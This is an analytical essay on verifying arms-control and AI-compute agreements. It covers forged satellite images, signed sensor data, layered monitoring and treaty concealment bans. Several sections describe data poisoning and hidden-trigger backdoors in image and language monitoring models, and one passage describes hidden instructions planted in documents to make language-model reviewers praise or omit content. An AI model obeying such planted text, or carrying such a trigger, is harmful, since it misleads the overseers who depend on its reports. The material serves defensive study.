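An attacker who knows about the check can try to avoid it. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published methods of detecting adversarial examples, mostly by designing new attacks for them. The Fourier check is therefore most useful for images whose origin the verifier cannot confirm, such as old archive pictures.

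### Fabricated satellite images and documents

Recent wars have produced many forged satellite images. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, one falsely showed damage at India's Adampur air base. Strick (2026) recounts in *OSINT Field Notes #13* that the analyst Damien Symon exposed it by checking recent images of the base.

In March 2026 the *Tehran Times*, a state-linked Iranian newspaper, posted "before" and "after" pictures of an American radar supposedly destroyed in Qatar. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the first picture to a genuine Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain from February 2025. The second was made with AI. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reported that it still showed a row of cars in the same positions as in the first. Iran had damaged the Bahrain base, but not in the way the picture showed.

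A fake from Niger got further. After militants attacked the airport in Niamey on 29 January 2026, news reports used a picture with AI-generated smoke and fire. The satellite company Vantor had photographed the airport that same day, and its comparison showed that the picture was not even of the right airport, according to isstracker.pl's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*

Forging satellite images briefly became even easier on 30 July 2026, when Google Earth added a tool that created them from a typed request. Matt Korda used it to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one, as he showed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). Google withdrew the tool the next day. Korda thought such images could cause panic and damage trust in satellite analysis, though he did not expect them to start wars or influence military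 targeting on their own.

Published accounts of these forgeries mention journalists and the public being misled, but no professional analysts. This is weak reassurance, because a forgery that fooled an analyst might never become known. Tal Hagin, who investigates wartime fakes, told PolitiFact that such fakes were becoming harder to identify, even for experts.

Fake images that hide something are more relevant to a treaty than fake images of fires. In August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that Yandex, Russia's most-used map service, had pasted copied forest over a missile site near Kronstadt. The edit was noticeable because the trees repeated. Marko Eklund, a former Finnish intelligence officer, called the edit pointless because Western and Ukrainian analysts use their own images, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's most-used map app is erasing a Baltic missile site*. Meduza's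 *Yandex digitally added forest to maps to hide Russian military sites* (2026) noted that foreign map services showed the missiles in images from before April but not in newer ones, so Russia may have moved them.

A purchased image may not be genuine. Strick recalls that in 2013 Hans Kristensen found that an aerial picture he had bought of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands had been doctored to cover a weapons storage area with trees, fields and invented roads. A verifier that depended on one supplier would be vulnerable to the same deception.

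Fakes also give governments an excuse to dismiss genuine evidence. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat expects more governments to claim that real images are fake, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). A verifier must therefore be able to prove to other governments where its images came from.

A document can also deceive the language models that read it by including hidden instructions. A person would not notice instructions in white text on a white page, but a model might follow them. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers, telling AI reviewers to praise the work. A state could plant similar text in a declaration or company report so that the monitor's summary left something out. The risk will grow as the IAEA carries out its 2026 plans to use AI more widely. A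 verifier can reduce it by giving the model only the text a person would see on the page and having people check a sample of the summaries against the originals.

### Protecting data from the sensor to the archive

Inspecting pixels is a poor main defence against altered images. According to Geoawesome, detectors often fail when forgers switch to a new image generator, and cropping an image or taking a screenshot of it can remove the traces that detectors rely on. A verifier that installs its own instruments can instead protect the data as soon as it is recorded.

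The first protection is a seal on the instrument's casing, which shows if someone has opened it but does not stop them from doing so. One traditional IAEA seal is a wire loop closed by a metal cap with random scratches inside. The agency photographs the scratches before use and checks them against the photographs when the seal comes back, so anyone who broke the seal would have to copy the scratches onto a replacement.

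Next, the instrument signs its data. A camera inside the sealed casing converts each image, together with the time and a running number, into a short code called a hash. It then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a digital signature. The verifier recalculates the hash from the file it receives and checks it against the signature with a matching public key. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so the Sandia alterations would fail the check even if nobody could see them. The verifier can also use the time and running number to detect gaps in the sequence and old images sent as new ones.

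Data has to be signed as close to the sensor as possible. If a computer further along the line signs it, anyone who controls the cable between the sensor and that computer can feed in false readings and get valid signatures for them. Stuxnet, for example, replayed recorded readings, and a signature added after the replay would have marked the recording as authentic.

Signatures also depend on keeping the key secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes AI chips that would prove their location by answering signed messages from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the answer only makes the chip seem farther away. But if a state extracted the chip's key, another machine at the declared site could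 answer while the chip was used somewhere else.

The inspected state may also fear that the verifier's equipment will leak secrets, and the verifier may fear that equipment supplied by the state will give false readings. The signatures used on sensor data can leak secrets too. In the late 1970s Gustavus Simmons, a Sandia mathematician, studied sensors that would have sent the Soviet Union signed data on how many American missile shelters were full. He found that the signatures could carry hidden information, which might have revealed which shelters held the missiles.

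One solution is to build the equipment jointly from an agreed design and choose at random which copies to use. Suppose the state makes ten copies, and the verifier installs one and takes four of the others apart. If the state has rigged two of the ten, the chance that the installed box is rigged and the four dismantled ones are clean is

2/10 × 70/126 ≈ 11 per cent.

No other number of rigged boxes gives the state a better chance. This assumes that experts would recognise a rigged box once they opened it, which is much harder if the alteration is inside a chip.

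Finally, the verifier compares readings from instruments that would be hard to falsify together, like the flow meter and thermometers in the reactor example. Operators' safety and security logs could help, but they often contain secrets. *Novel Approaches to Enhancing Anomaly Detection and Surety in Safeguards Data* (2025) proposes using multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets a verifier and an operator calculate a result from their combined data without showing each other the underlying records.

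### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature shows that the data came from a particular instrument and that nobody has changed them since. It does not show whether someone set up the scene to mislead inspectors. A sealed thermometer in a bucket of cold water will produce correct, signed readings of the water's temperature. A power meter on a data centre's declared cable will produce correct, signed readings for that cable even if a second, undeclared cable feeds another hall.

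Russian soldiers have staged scenes in Ukraine to mislead analysts who map the front line, according to *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group that produces such maps. Since at least September 2025, the soldiers have slipped into places Russia did not control and raised flags there. A digital signature on a video of one of these flag raisings would have been valid, because the soldiers and the flag were really there.

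Russian sources later began adding the soldiers with AI. ISW counted at least 35 suspected cases between June and August 2026, and detection software identified at least 10 of them with high confidence. The background usually showed the claimed settlement, so matching landmarks to a map could not expose the fake. A digital signature made by the camera could have revealed the added soldiers, but not the earlier staging.

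Inspectors have to check both what an instrument is measuring and whether anyone has tampered with it. At an enrichment plant, a camera can show that a cylinder has not moved since the last visit, but inspectors still have to weigh it and measure its radiation to know what is inside.

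## Corrupted training data and hidden triggers in models

Even a genuine, signed image is of little use if the monitoring model has learned to misread it. Developers train an image model on thousands of pictures with labels such as "data centre" or "warehouse". The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn pixels into a score, until the scores match the labels. Anyone who can change the labels or choose the pictures can therefore influence what the model flags years later.

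Treaty-monitoring models are especially vulnerable to corrupted training data because real violations are rare. Suppose a verifier has 100,000 labelled pictures of ordinary buildings and 40 of secret nuclear plants. Someone who relabels 20 of the plants as warehouses alters only 0.02 per cent of the collection, but half of the examples of secret plants. Overall accuracy would barely reveal the damage, since a model that missed all 40 plants would still label 99.96 per cent of the pictures correctly.

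### How a state can influence the examples

The best pictures of a state's facilities often come from the state itself, or from inspectors at sites it has opened to them. The state can therefore bias a monitoring model trained on these pictures without forging anything. If it declares only data centres with fans on the roof, the model may learn to look for fans and miss a hidden data centre cooled by river water. Every picture would be authentic and correctly labelled, so the digital signatures that protect live data would not help.

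A state could also use inspections to feed a monitor misleading examples. If inspectors visit ten of its cold stores with oversized cooling systems and find frozen food in all of them, analysts will correctly label them harmless. A monitor retrained on those labels may then give a lower score to a similar building full of AI chips. No state is publicly known to have done this, but a verifier that retrains its monitor on inspection results should expect attempts.

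A developer who took training pictures from Yandex's public maps could have included the fake forest over the missile site near Kronstadt. Some large public collections are spread over many websites. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of an IARPA research programme on backdoors, describes how an attacker could buy a lapsed web address and replace the files there. Many developers also start from a ready-made model, which may already contain a backdoor.

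### Three kinds of damage

*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes poisoning that makes a model unreliable from a backdoor, which leaves the model's performance intact until a trigger appears. Poisoning could also make a treaty-monitoring model miss one kind of site. The invented figures below show how each kind of damage would appear in a test.

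| Monitor | Ordinary violations found | Underground sites found | Sites with the trigger found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| General loss of accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Blind spot | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Backdoor | 90% | 90% | 5% |

Corrupting training data to lower a model's overall accuracy would gain a cheating party little except delay, because any honest test would reveal the loss. A test would reveal a blind spot for one kind of site only if it included enough sites of that kind. Blind spots can also arise without sabotage, so the verifier would struggle to prove that anyone had caused one.

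Ordinary testing is least likely to reveal a backdoor, because only the attacker knows the trigger. But to use one, the state has to corrupt the model's training and later get the trigger into the image, either by placing it on the ground or by altering the image file.

### Experiments on satellite images

*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) credits Ethan Brewer, Jason Lin and Dan Runfola with the first backdoor experiments on satellite image models, published the same year. They used one set of land-use images and one of roads graded by quality, with a white square 25 pixels wide as the trigger. The attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending largely on which categories they tried to make the model confuse. They also tested two defences that look for unusual activity inside the network and found both generally ineffective.

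In images with 30-centimetre pixels, the square would be 7.5 metres wide on the ground, so a satellite could see it on a large roof, unlike most of the printed patches researchers have tested. But Brewer and colleagues added the square only to image files.

Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, compared the white square with a much fainter trigger that slightly changes a picture's overall appearance. They altered 30 per cent of the training pictures and gave them false labels. The table shows their results for ResNet18, a widely used model, on two collections of aerial and satellite pictures.

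| Collection and trigger | Accuracy on clean pictures, no poisoning | Accuracy on clean pictures, after poisoning | Triggered pictures misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced, white square | 95.7% | 83.7% | 45.1% |
| UC Merced, faint trigger | 95.7% | 92.2% | 73.3% |
| AID, white square | 94.7% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| AID, faint trigger | 94.7% | 91.7% | 96.2% |

The faint trigger did more damage than the square in both collections, and it lowered accuracy on clean pictures by at most 3.5 points. A verifier could easily overlook a drop that small. A verifier that has only the corrupted collection might even overlook the 12-point drop in the first row, because it would have no clean model for comparison.

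An inspected state could not normally alter 30 per cent of a large image collection. But the UC Merced training set had only 1,050 pictures, so 30 per cent was 315. A verifier's collection of pictures of secret nuclear plants might be even smaller.

The experiments probably overstate the danger in some respects. Dräger and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a successful attack, but a treaty violator needs the model to classify a violation as something harmless. They also did not report how an unpoisoned model classified the pictures containing the trigger, so the change in appearance may have caused some of the errors even without poisoning.

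They tested no defences. Eight published defences have performed poorly against triggers in remote-sensing images, and none stopped a trigger hidden in only some of the colour bands.

Software that reads a plant's instruments is vulnerable too. For *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (2022), Spirito, Gomez and colleagues gave teams at two American universities six ways to attack machine-learning systems at nuclear sites, including poisoning and hidden triggers. Both teams subverted a model. These were prototypes built for research, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they would work against a protected system.

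### What 250 documents can do

A monitor may also use a language model to read declarations and company reports. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, to find out how much corrupted text a backdoor requires. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The study was a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

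An attack using 250 corrupted documents created a working backdoor in models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. An attack using 100 documents failed.

A verifier therefore cannot protect itself just by limiting each state's share of the training data. Under a 1 per cent limit, each state can still supply 1,000 documents to a collection of 100,000.

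The researchers found the same pattern when they further trained an existing model, which is closer to what a verifier would do. In this test, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of corrupted examples the attack needed.

The figure of 250 comes from language models and a very simple behaviour, so a verifier cannot use it to estimate how many corrupted pictures an image model can tolerate. Teaching a language model to leave one kind of facility out of its summaries might take more corrupted documents. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They did not test whether backdoors would remain after the full training that companies give a model before release.

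Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the corrupted examples before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. It also argues that attackers find it harder to get their documents into the training data than to write enough of them. An inspected state may have less trouble getting documents in, because a treaty obliges it to send them to the verifier. The verifier can keep the defender's advantage by recording who supplied each file, so that it can later retrain the model without one state's files.

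### Searching for an unknown trigger

IARPA's TrojAI programme gave research teams a mixture of clean and backdoored models and asked them to identify which were backdoored. Reese and colleagues describe two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that would produce the attacker's chosen answer. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful.

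In one official test round with language models, detectors from four teams separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. The evaluators then tried those detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95 per cent of the time. Performance varied widely and at worst was roughly as good as guessing. In an earlier round, which used models that answer questions about a text, weaker triggers made little difference to most detectors.

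An unreliable trigger would be less useful for hiding a building, which has to escape notice every time a satellite passes. If a trigger worked 95 per cent of the time and each pass were independent, it would have an 8 per cent chance of working on 50 passes in a row. Real passes are not independent, because the same roof appears in every image, but a cheat would still want a reliable trigger, which is the kind the best detectors found.

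The contest was also easier than a verifier's task because the teams usually had example models, both clean and backdoored, to learn from, while a verifier may have only one model of its kind. Reese and colleagues report that detectors often fit their training examples too closely, and that methods developed for images often failed on language.

Clean models can also set off the detectors. A model whose training images show cows mainly on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and this shortcut can look like a planted trigger. In a treaty dispute, one side could mistake such a flaw for sabotage.

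Recovering a hidden trigger might help to resolve suspicions about a model, but people do not always recognise what the software finds. In one competition, 100 people tried to identify recovered triggers from eight options. With one team's method, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish but only 5 per cent recognised the texture of elephant skin.

Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one. Reese and colleagues call it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. A verifier that finds a backdoor should therefore train a new model on data it trusts, then use that model to recheck its archive.

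### Who should train the monitor?

Jingjie He's *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025) lists control over access to data and models among six defences for satellite monitoring. Under a treaty, the two sides may disagree about who should have that access. If both can examine the monitoring system, they can check it for planted faults, but they also learn what it misses.

Separate national models avoid this problem. Each state trains its own monitor in secret, much as it already runs its own satellites, so a rival has less chance to corrupt it or study its weaknesses. Two monitors built independently are also less likely to miss the same site, unless both started from the same public model. Other governments don't have to trust an alarm from a secret program, because the alarm is only used to direct analysts to a site. The analysts can then show those governments the image, which is much easier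 to judge than the model. This option works less well for states that cannot afford their own satellites and analysts.

The case for training a model jointly is strongest when an alarm alone has consequences, such as an automatic right to inspect. A state would find it harder to dismiss an alarm from software that its own engineers had helped to build and check. Each side could also contribute examples of facilities that the other has never seen up close. In TrojAI, combinations of detectors from several teams outperformed combinations from a single team, which supports having each side search the model separately for hidden triggers.

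However, sharing the model gives a cheat full knowledge of it, which makes calculated patterns most effective. Even full access may not reveal a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find.

The partners can reduce this risk by training a second version without the inspected state's data and running both versions on every new image. If the state had used its data to plant a backdoor, a site with the trigger would score low in the first version but could still score high in the second. The verifier would notice the disagreement without knowing the trigger. The second version would have fewer training examples, so many of the disagreements would be false alarms. The method also would not detect a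 backdoor that came from a public model used for both versions.

Secret test sets let outsiders measure a monitor's performance without learning exactly what it misses. In TrojAI, for example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran each team's program on hidden models, using computers with no internet connection, and returned the scores. A neutral agency could do the same with images of known sites. It would have to limit the number of attempts, because repeated scores could reveal what the test contained.

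The main weakness of secret tests is the shortage of real examples. A monitor that found all 20 underground sites in a test could still, at 95 per cent confidence, miss up to 14 per cent of such sites (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). With only five sites, the figure rises to 45 per cent. Secret tests are also unlikely to include an attacker's trigger.

Images from independent satellites are the most direct protection against images that the inspected state has selected or altered. A verifier could compare images of the same site from suppliers in different countries. But satellite images do not come with reliable labels. If the verifier relies on the state's declaration to label a building a warehouse, the state still controls part of the training data. The verifier therefore needs independent evidence of what the buildings are for, especially for the few examples of violations used to train the monitor.

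## Combining sensors, treaty rules and human inspection

Several sources are harder to fool than one, provided that a single trick does not weaken all of them. Suppose a verifier looks for a hidden data centre with an ordinary satellite camera, a thermal sensor and a radar, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding it. All three miss it 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5³), so at least one finds it 87.5 per cent of the time. If burying the site cuts each sensor's chance to 20 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³).

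Suppose the radar is replaced with a whistleblower programme that also has a 50 per cent chance of success. Burying the site does not affect the programme, so the combined chance is 68 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5). A new kind of evidence can therefore be more useful than another satellite sensor, even if the two do equally well on sites above ground.

Average results can hide this weakness. Suppose each of three sources finds 90 per cent of easy sites and 10 per cent of hard ones, and half of all hidden sites are hard. Each source then finds half of the sites overall, so a verifier who assumed the sources were independent would expect all three together to find 87.5 per cent. They would actually find 63.5 per cent, because they mostly find the same sites. If a state built only hard sites, the three sources would find about 27 per cent of them.

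The verifier also has to decide how many sources must agree. The table uses the three satellite sensors from the first example. It assumes that each sensor wrongly flags 1 per cent of 20,000 innocent buildings and, as before, that the sensors' errors are independent.

| Rule for flagging a site | Chance of finding a site above ground | Chance of finding a buried site | Innocent buildings flagged |
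|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 87.5% | 49% | 594 |
| At least two | 50% | 10% | 6 |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.8% | Almost none |

Requiring two sensors to agree removes nearly all false alarms but misses nine out of ten buried sites. A verifier could instead gather more evidence when one sensor raises an alarm, and require agreement only before requesting an inspection.

### Which sources fail together

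| Source | How a state could defeat it | What else this would weaken | What could still expose the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Bury the site | Thermal and radar images | Power records, chip accounting, whistleblowers |
| Power records | Generate its own electricity | Little else | Satellite images, chip accounting, whistleblowers |
| Chip accounting | Use smuggled chips | Monitoring devices fitted to declared chips | Satellite images, power records, whistleblowers |
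| Whistleblowers | Employ a small, loyal staff | Interviews | Satellite images, power records, chip accounting |
| Visits | Refuse entry | Cameras and seals that inspectors maintain | Satellite images, whistleblowers |

A determined state would combine these methods, some of which are feasible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, about what 100,000 H100-equivalents need. A buried site with its own reactor would not show up in satellite images or power records, but the reactor would add a lot of waste heat to hide. According to the same study, methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from other underground works.

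Technical deception affects human sources least. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that whistleblowers would come forward, because states would probably accept its strict agreement only if many people already feared AI. This is plausible for a large company, but less so for a military project that selects staff for loyalty.

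Visits add little to the search because inspectors usually visit sites that another source has flagged. The right to inspect a site does not help if every other source has missed it.

### Bans on concealment

A treaty can also restrict concealment. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an interim agreement on missile launchers, known as SALT I. Neither provided for inspections. Instead, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded them. A verifier could then object to a cover without proving what was underneath.

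The two governments soon disagreed about shelters over American missile silos. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes the State Department's account of the dispute. Since 1962 the United States had put small shelters over its Minuteman silos to keep out the weather during building work. In 1973 it began using shelters of about 250 square metres, nearly four times the size of the largest earlier ones. Between 4 and 12 of these were in place at any time, each for 10 days to 4 weeks.

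The Soviet Union complained that the shelters amounted to deliberate concealment. The United States replied that they only gave protection from the weather, and the agreement exempted existing construction practices. In early 1977 the United States cut the shelters to about half their size, but the Soviets said they still blocked the view. In November 1978 the Soviets added that the shelters made it harder to tell silos for single-warhead missiles from those for multiple-warhead missiles.

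The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979. The two sides then agreed, as part of the SALT II treaty, not to put shelters over silos if they impeded verification by national technical means. A shelter that blocked the view would break this rule whatever its purpose, so the two sides no longer had to argue about motives.

The United States had a similar complaint in early 1977, when it saw a large net over a Soviet test silo that was being converted. The Soviets denied that the 1972 agreement applied, but later removed the net. The two governments handled such complaints in a private commission. Robert Buchheim, its American head, said the secrecy made the discussions candid.

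Neither side could force the other to uncover anything, so the ban worked only because both wanted the agreements to last. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, yet both countries observed it until 1986.

A similar ban would be harder to write for data centres. A missile silo does not normally need a roof, but every data centre has one, and some commercial designs already keep fans or substations out of sight. The treaty would have to specify what must stay visible, such as cooling equipment and incoming power lines.

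### START's open displays

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, had to deal with missiles on trucks and trains, which survive an attack by being hard to find. The treaty text in the US State Department's *START Treaty* kept the general ban on concealment but exempted covers at missile bases and shelters against the weather. In return, each side could ask the other to bring weapons into the open for viewing by satellite.

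Each side could request seven displays a year, but no more than two at the same base. For truck-mounted missiles, the host opened the roofs of their garages and parked the launchers beside the garages or halfway out of them. For trains, it pulled the whole train into view, and for bombers, it brought out every aircraft at the base that it could readily move. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and continue until 18 hours after the request.

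Twelve hours could be enough to drive an undeclared launcher away. Under New START, which succeeded the 1991 treaty, Russia had one hour before it had to lock down a base for inspection, and American inspectors saw that this was often long enough to move mobile launchers out. The 1991 treaty made this kind of evasion harder by limiting garage space. A restricted area for truck-mounted missiles could cover at most five square kilometres and hold at most ten launchers, and its garages could not have room for more launchers than the state had declared there. With spare garages, a state could have moved launchers between them to hide their location, as the United States had once planned to do with its MX missiles.

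### Opening a silo for a satellite

In November 2025, Igor Morić of Princeton University and Matt Korda proposed extending this idea in a report for the Federation of American Scientists. Russia had suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and opposed inspections on its territory. Under the proposal, the United States and Russia would keep the treaty's limits and resume exchanging data, but satellites would replace on-site inspections. The inspecting side would choose a silo or a submarine in port and name a time, and the host would open the hatch as a satellite passed overhead.

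On-site inspectors had already used a version of this check. Under the rules reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex 1*, they confirmed a silo's coordinates, and the host then opened the door to show there was no missile inside.

A satellite has a worse view. Commercial images with a ground sample distance of 30 centimetres can show the inside of an open silo, but may not show whether it holds a missile. In one picture of a submarine, five bumps in the open tubes could be either missile canisters or protective water seals. Military satellites can take sharper images. An American one that President Trump posted online in 2019 had a ground sample distance of 10 centimetres or less.

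Under a limit on missiles, the host could cheat by putting a cover inside a loaded silo so that it looked empty. A dummy missile would not help, because it would count towards the limit. Morić and Korda suggest lighting the silos, painting the missiles in distinctive colours and putting radar reflectors in the empty silos. But a state that wants an attacker to waste warheads on empty silos would have a reason to refuse these measures.

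Suppose a state declares 50 silos empty but has secretly loaded 5 of them. If the verifier picks 10 of the 50 at random, it has a 69 per cent chance of opening at least one loaded silo. If a cover inside the silo hides the missile half the time, the chance of detecting the violation falls to 42 per cent.

Opening hatches does not reveal undeclared weapons, so the plan also relies on satellites to spot new silos and on large codes painted on bombers and mobile launchers. The plan would also make secret warhead movements easier to see. The host could cover the roads at storage sites with compacted sand or lay metal chains across them, so that passing trucks left marks that a radar satellite could detect. Concrete blocks in front of the bunker doors would force the host to bring in heavy equipment before removing anything.

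AI software would do the routine monitoring. It would count and classify bombers in radar images, then direct a sharper camera to read their codes once the sky cleared. It would also flag unusual ground disturbances around storage sites. The report illustrates the aircraft count with images of a Russian air base from 2020, but these don't show how well the software would handle dummy aircraft.

### What the proposal gives up

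Morić and Korda concede that satellites would at first be less likely than inspectors to detect cheating, and that a state could probably move a few weapons unseen. Satellite images could show how many re-entry vehicles were on an uncovered missile but not whether they contained nuclear warheads, so the count would only set an upper limit on the number of warheads. A state might also pass off the loading of a missile as maintenance. Loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass overhead more often than that to guarantee seeing it.

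One argument is that a large violation would be visible even without inspections. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US government had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, but thought it might have slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads during parts of 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this finding came from national technical means, not inspections. Remote monitoring could therefore rule out a large build-up, but could not settle whether there had been a small violation.

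That may be good enough for nuclear forces of this size. The United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. A few extra warheads among 1,550 would hardly change the military balance, but a single hidden site could be a militarily significant violation of an AI agreement.

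New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year without verification, but Trump had not formally replied. Hours after the treaty ended, Trump called for a new one instead of an extension of the old limits (Sasipornkarn, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*, 2026). The satellite plan avoids the dispute over inspectors, but both governments must still be willing to open their silos on request.

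### Six layers for AI

An open roof would show that a building contains computers, but not what they are calculating. Baker and colleagues therefore rely mainly on evidence from the chips and the people who work with them. Their scheme is meant for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It must verify that declared work is what the state claims, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

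| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip does | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | The verifier probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
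| Whistleblower programmes | Protect and reward staff who report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Other governments cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues argue that these six layers are largely independent and that any one of them, fully developed, could verify compliance. The three that depend on people could start soonest. The three technical layers need considerable research, and until it is done a state could probably evade them.

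The layers may be less independent than they look. A network tap or a power meter monitors only the equipment it is attached to, so a state with a stock of unregistered chips could avoid both. Isolating staff and threatening their families would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, six independent layers would expose it 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁶). If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that depend on people, the figure would be 51 per cent (1 − 0.7²).

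The best tests of such a scheme would therefore attack several layers at once, because a team that tried to defeat only the power meter would learn little about whether the same preparations also defeated the network tap.

### When better monitoring reveals too much

Every added source also gives the verifier more information about the inspected state. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that this could make better monitoring less acceptable. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, each side would want to know how many chips the other had, how it connected them and how heavily it used them. The same information could reveal how quickly a rival could mobilise its computers for a crisis and which sites did military work.

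AI makes the problem worse because it can extract more from the same data. A series of routine compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. The inspected state also has to consider what future software might find in data the verifier has stored.

Daley describes a feedback loop. Fear of spying leads the inspected state to restrict access, which increases doubt about compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven, and they failed to agree on such a ban.

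States have disclosed very sensitive information before. Baker points out that nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The 1991 START treaty required each side to broadcast the technical data from most of its missile tests without encryption. These precedents show that states can accept intrusive rules, but they are weaker evidence that states would do so for AI. Many of the missile bases were already visible to satellites, while a rival could copy and use a laboratory's code and training methods.

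Another reply is to build equipment that reports only whether the inspected state has complied, a property Daley calls "filterability". The verifier would test how much else its equipment revealed over many uses, limit how long it kept the data, and let the inspected state check both. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but Daley accepts that nobody has shown the approach would work for a whole treaty against a hostile government. Filterability also could not limit what a rival's intelligence agencies inferred from other sources.

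Secrecy may also be an excuse. Michael Gleason, a space-policy analyst at The Aerospace Corporation, examined the failure of talks on anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration publicly blamed the difficulty of verification, but it rejected limits mainly because they might restrict its planned missile defences in space, so better verification technology would not have changed its mind.

Daley's loop is an argument about how governments would behave, and no AI agreement has yet tested it. But it suggests that a verifier should compare sources by what they reveal as well as by what they detect. For example, a power meter for a whole site may be easier to accept than a tap that copies all the data, even if the meter detects fewer violations.

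### What people add, and how they fail

People have to decide what the evidence means, whatever its source, and they can look for an innocent explanation that a monitor's designers never considered. In 1975 American officials investigated signs that the Soviet Union might be blinding US satellites, perhaps with lasers. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, analysts traced the signals to several large fires at broken gas pipelines. The press still reported the events as Soviet violations. Human inspectors can also notice things nobody told them to look for, such as the oversized power supply at Iraq's supposed transformer factory.

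Several good sources can fail together when analysts interpret all the evidence through the same mistaken assumptions, as they did before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and India's nuclear tests in 1998. Suppose three sources together detect 87.5 per cent of violations, but analysts dismiss half of the correct alarms because they do not expect that kind of cheating. The system then catches only about 44 per cent of violations, and adding more sensors could not raise that above 50 per cent.

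Separate teams could reduce this risk by judging each source before seeing the others' conclusions. The verifier could also require a written reason whenever an analyst dismisses an alarm, and have another team review a sample of the dismissals.

It is hard to say how often human analysts find hidden violations, because the ones they miss may never be discovered. As the American reconnaissance specialist Amrom Katz remarked, "we have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden" (quoted by Everard in *Arms Control Discourse*). This also makes it hard to compare analysts with software, since neither can be scored on violations that both have missed.

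People are also slow to act on what they find. Gleason notes that the United States first raised concerns about a banned Russian missile in May 2013, declared a violation in July 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. A site with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips could exceed even the loosest proposed limit on AI training in about five months. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences, because a warning is too late once the state has trained and copied the model.
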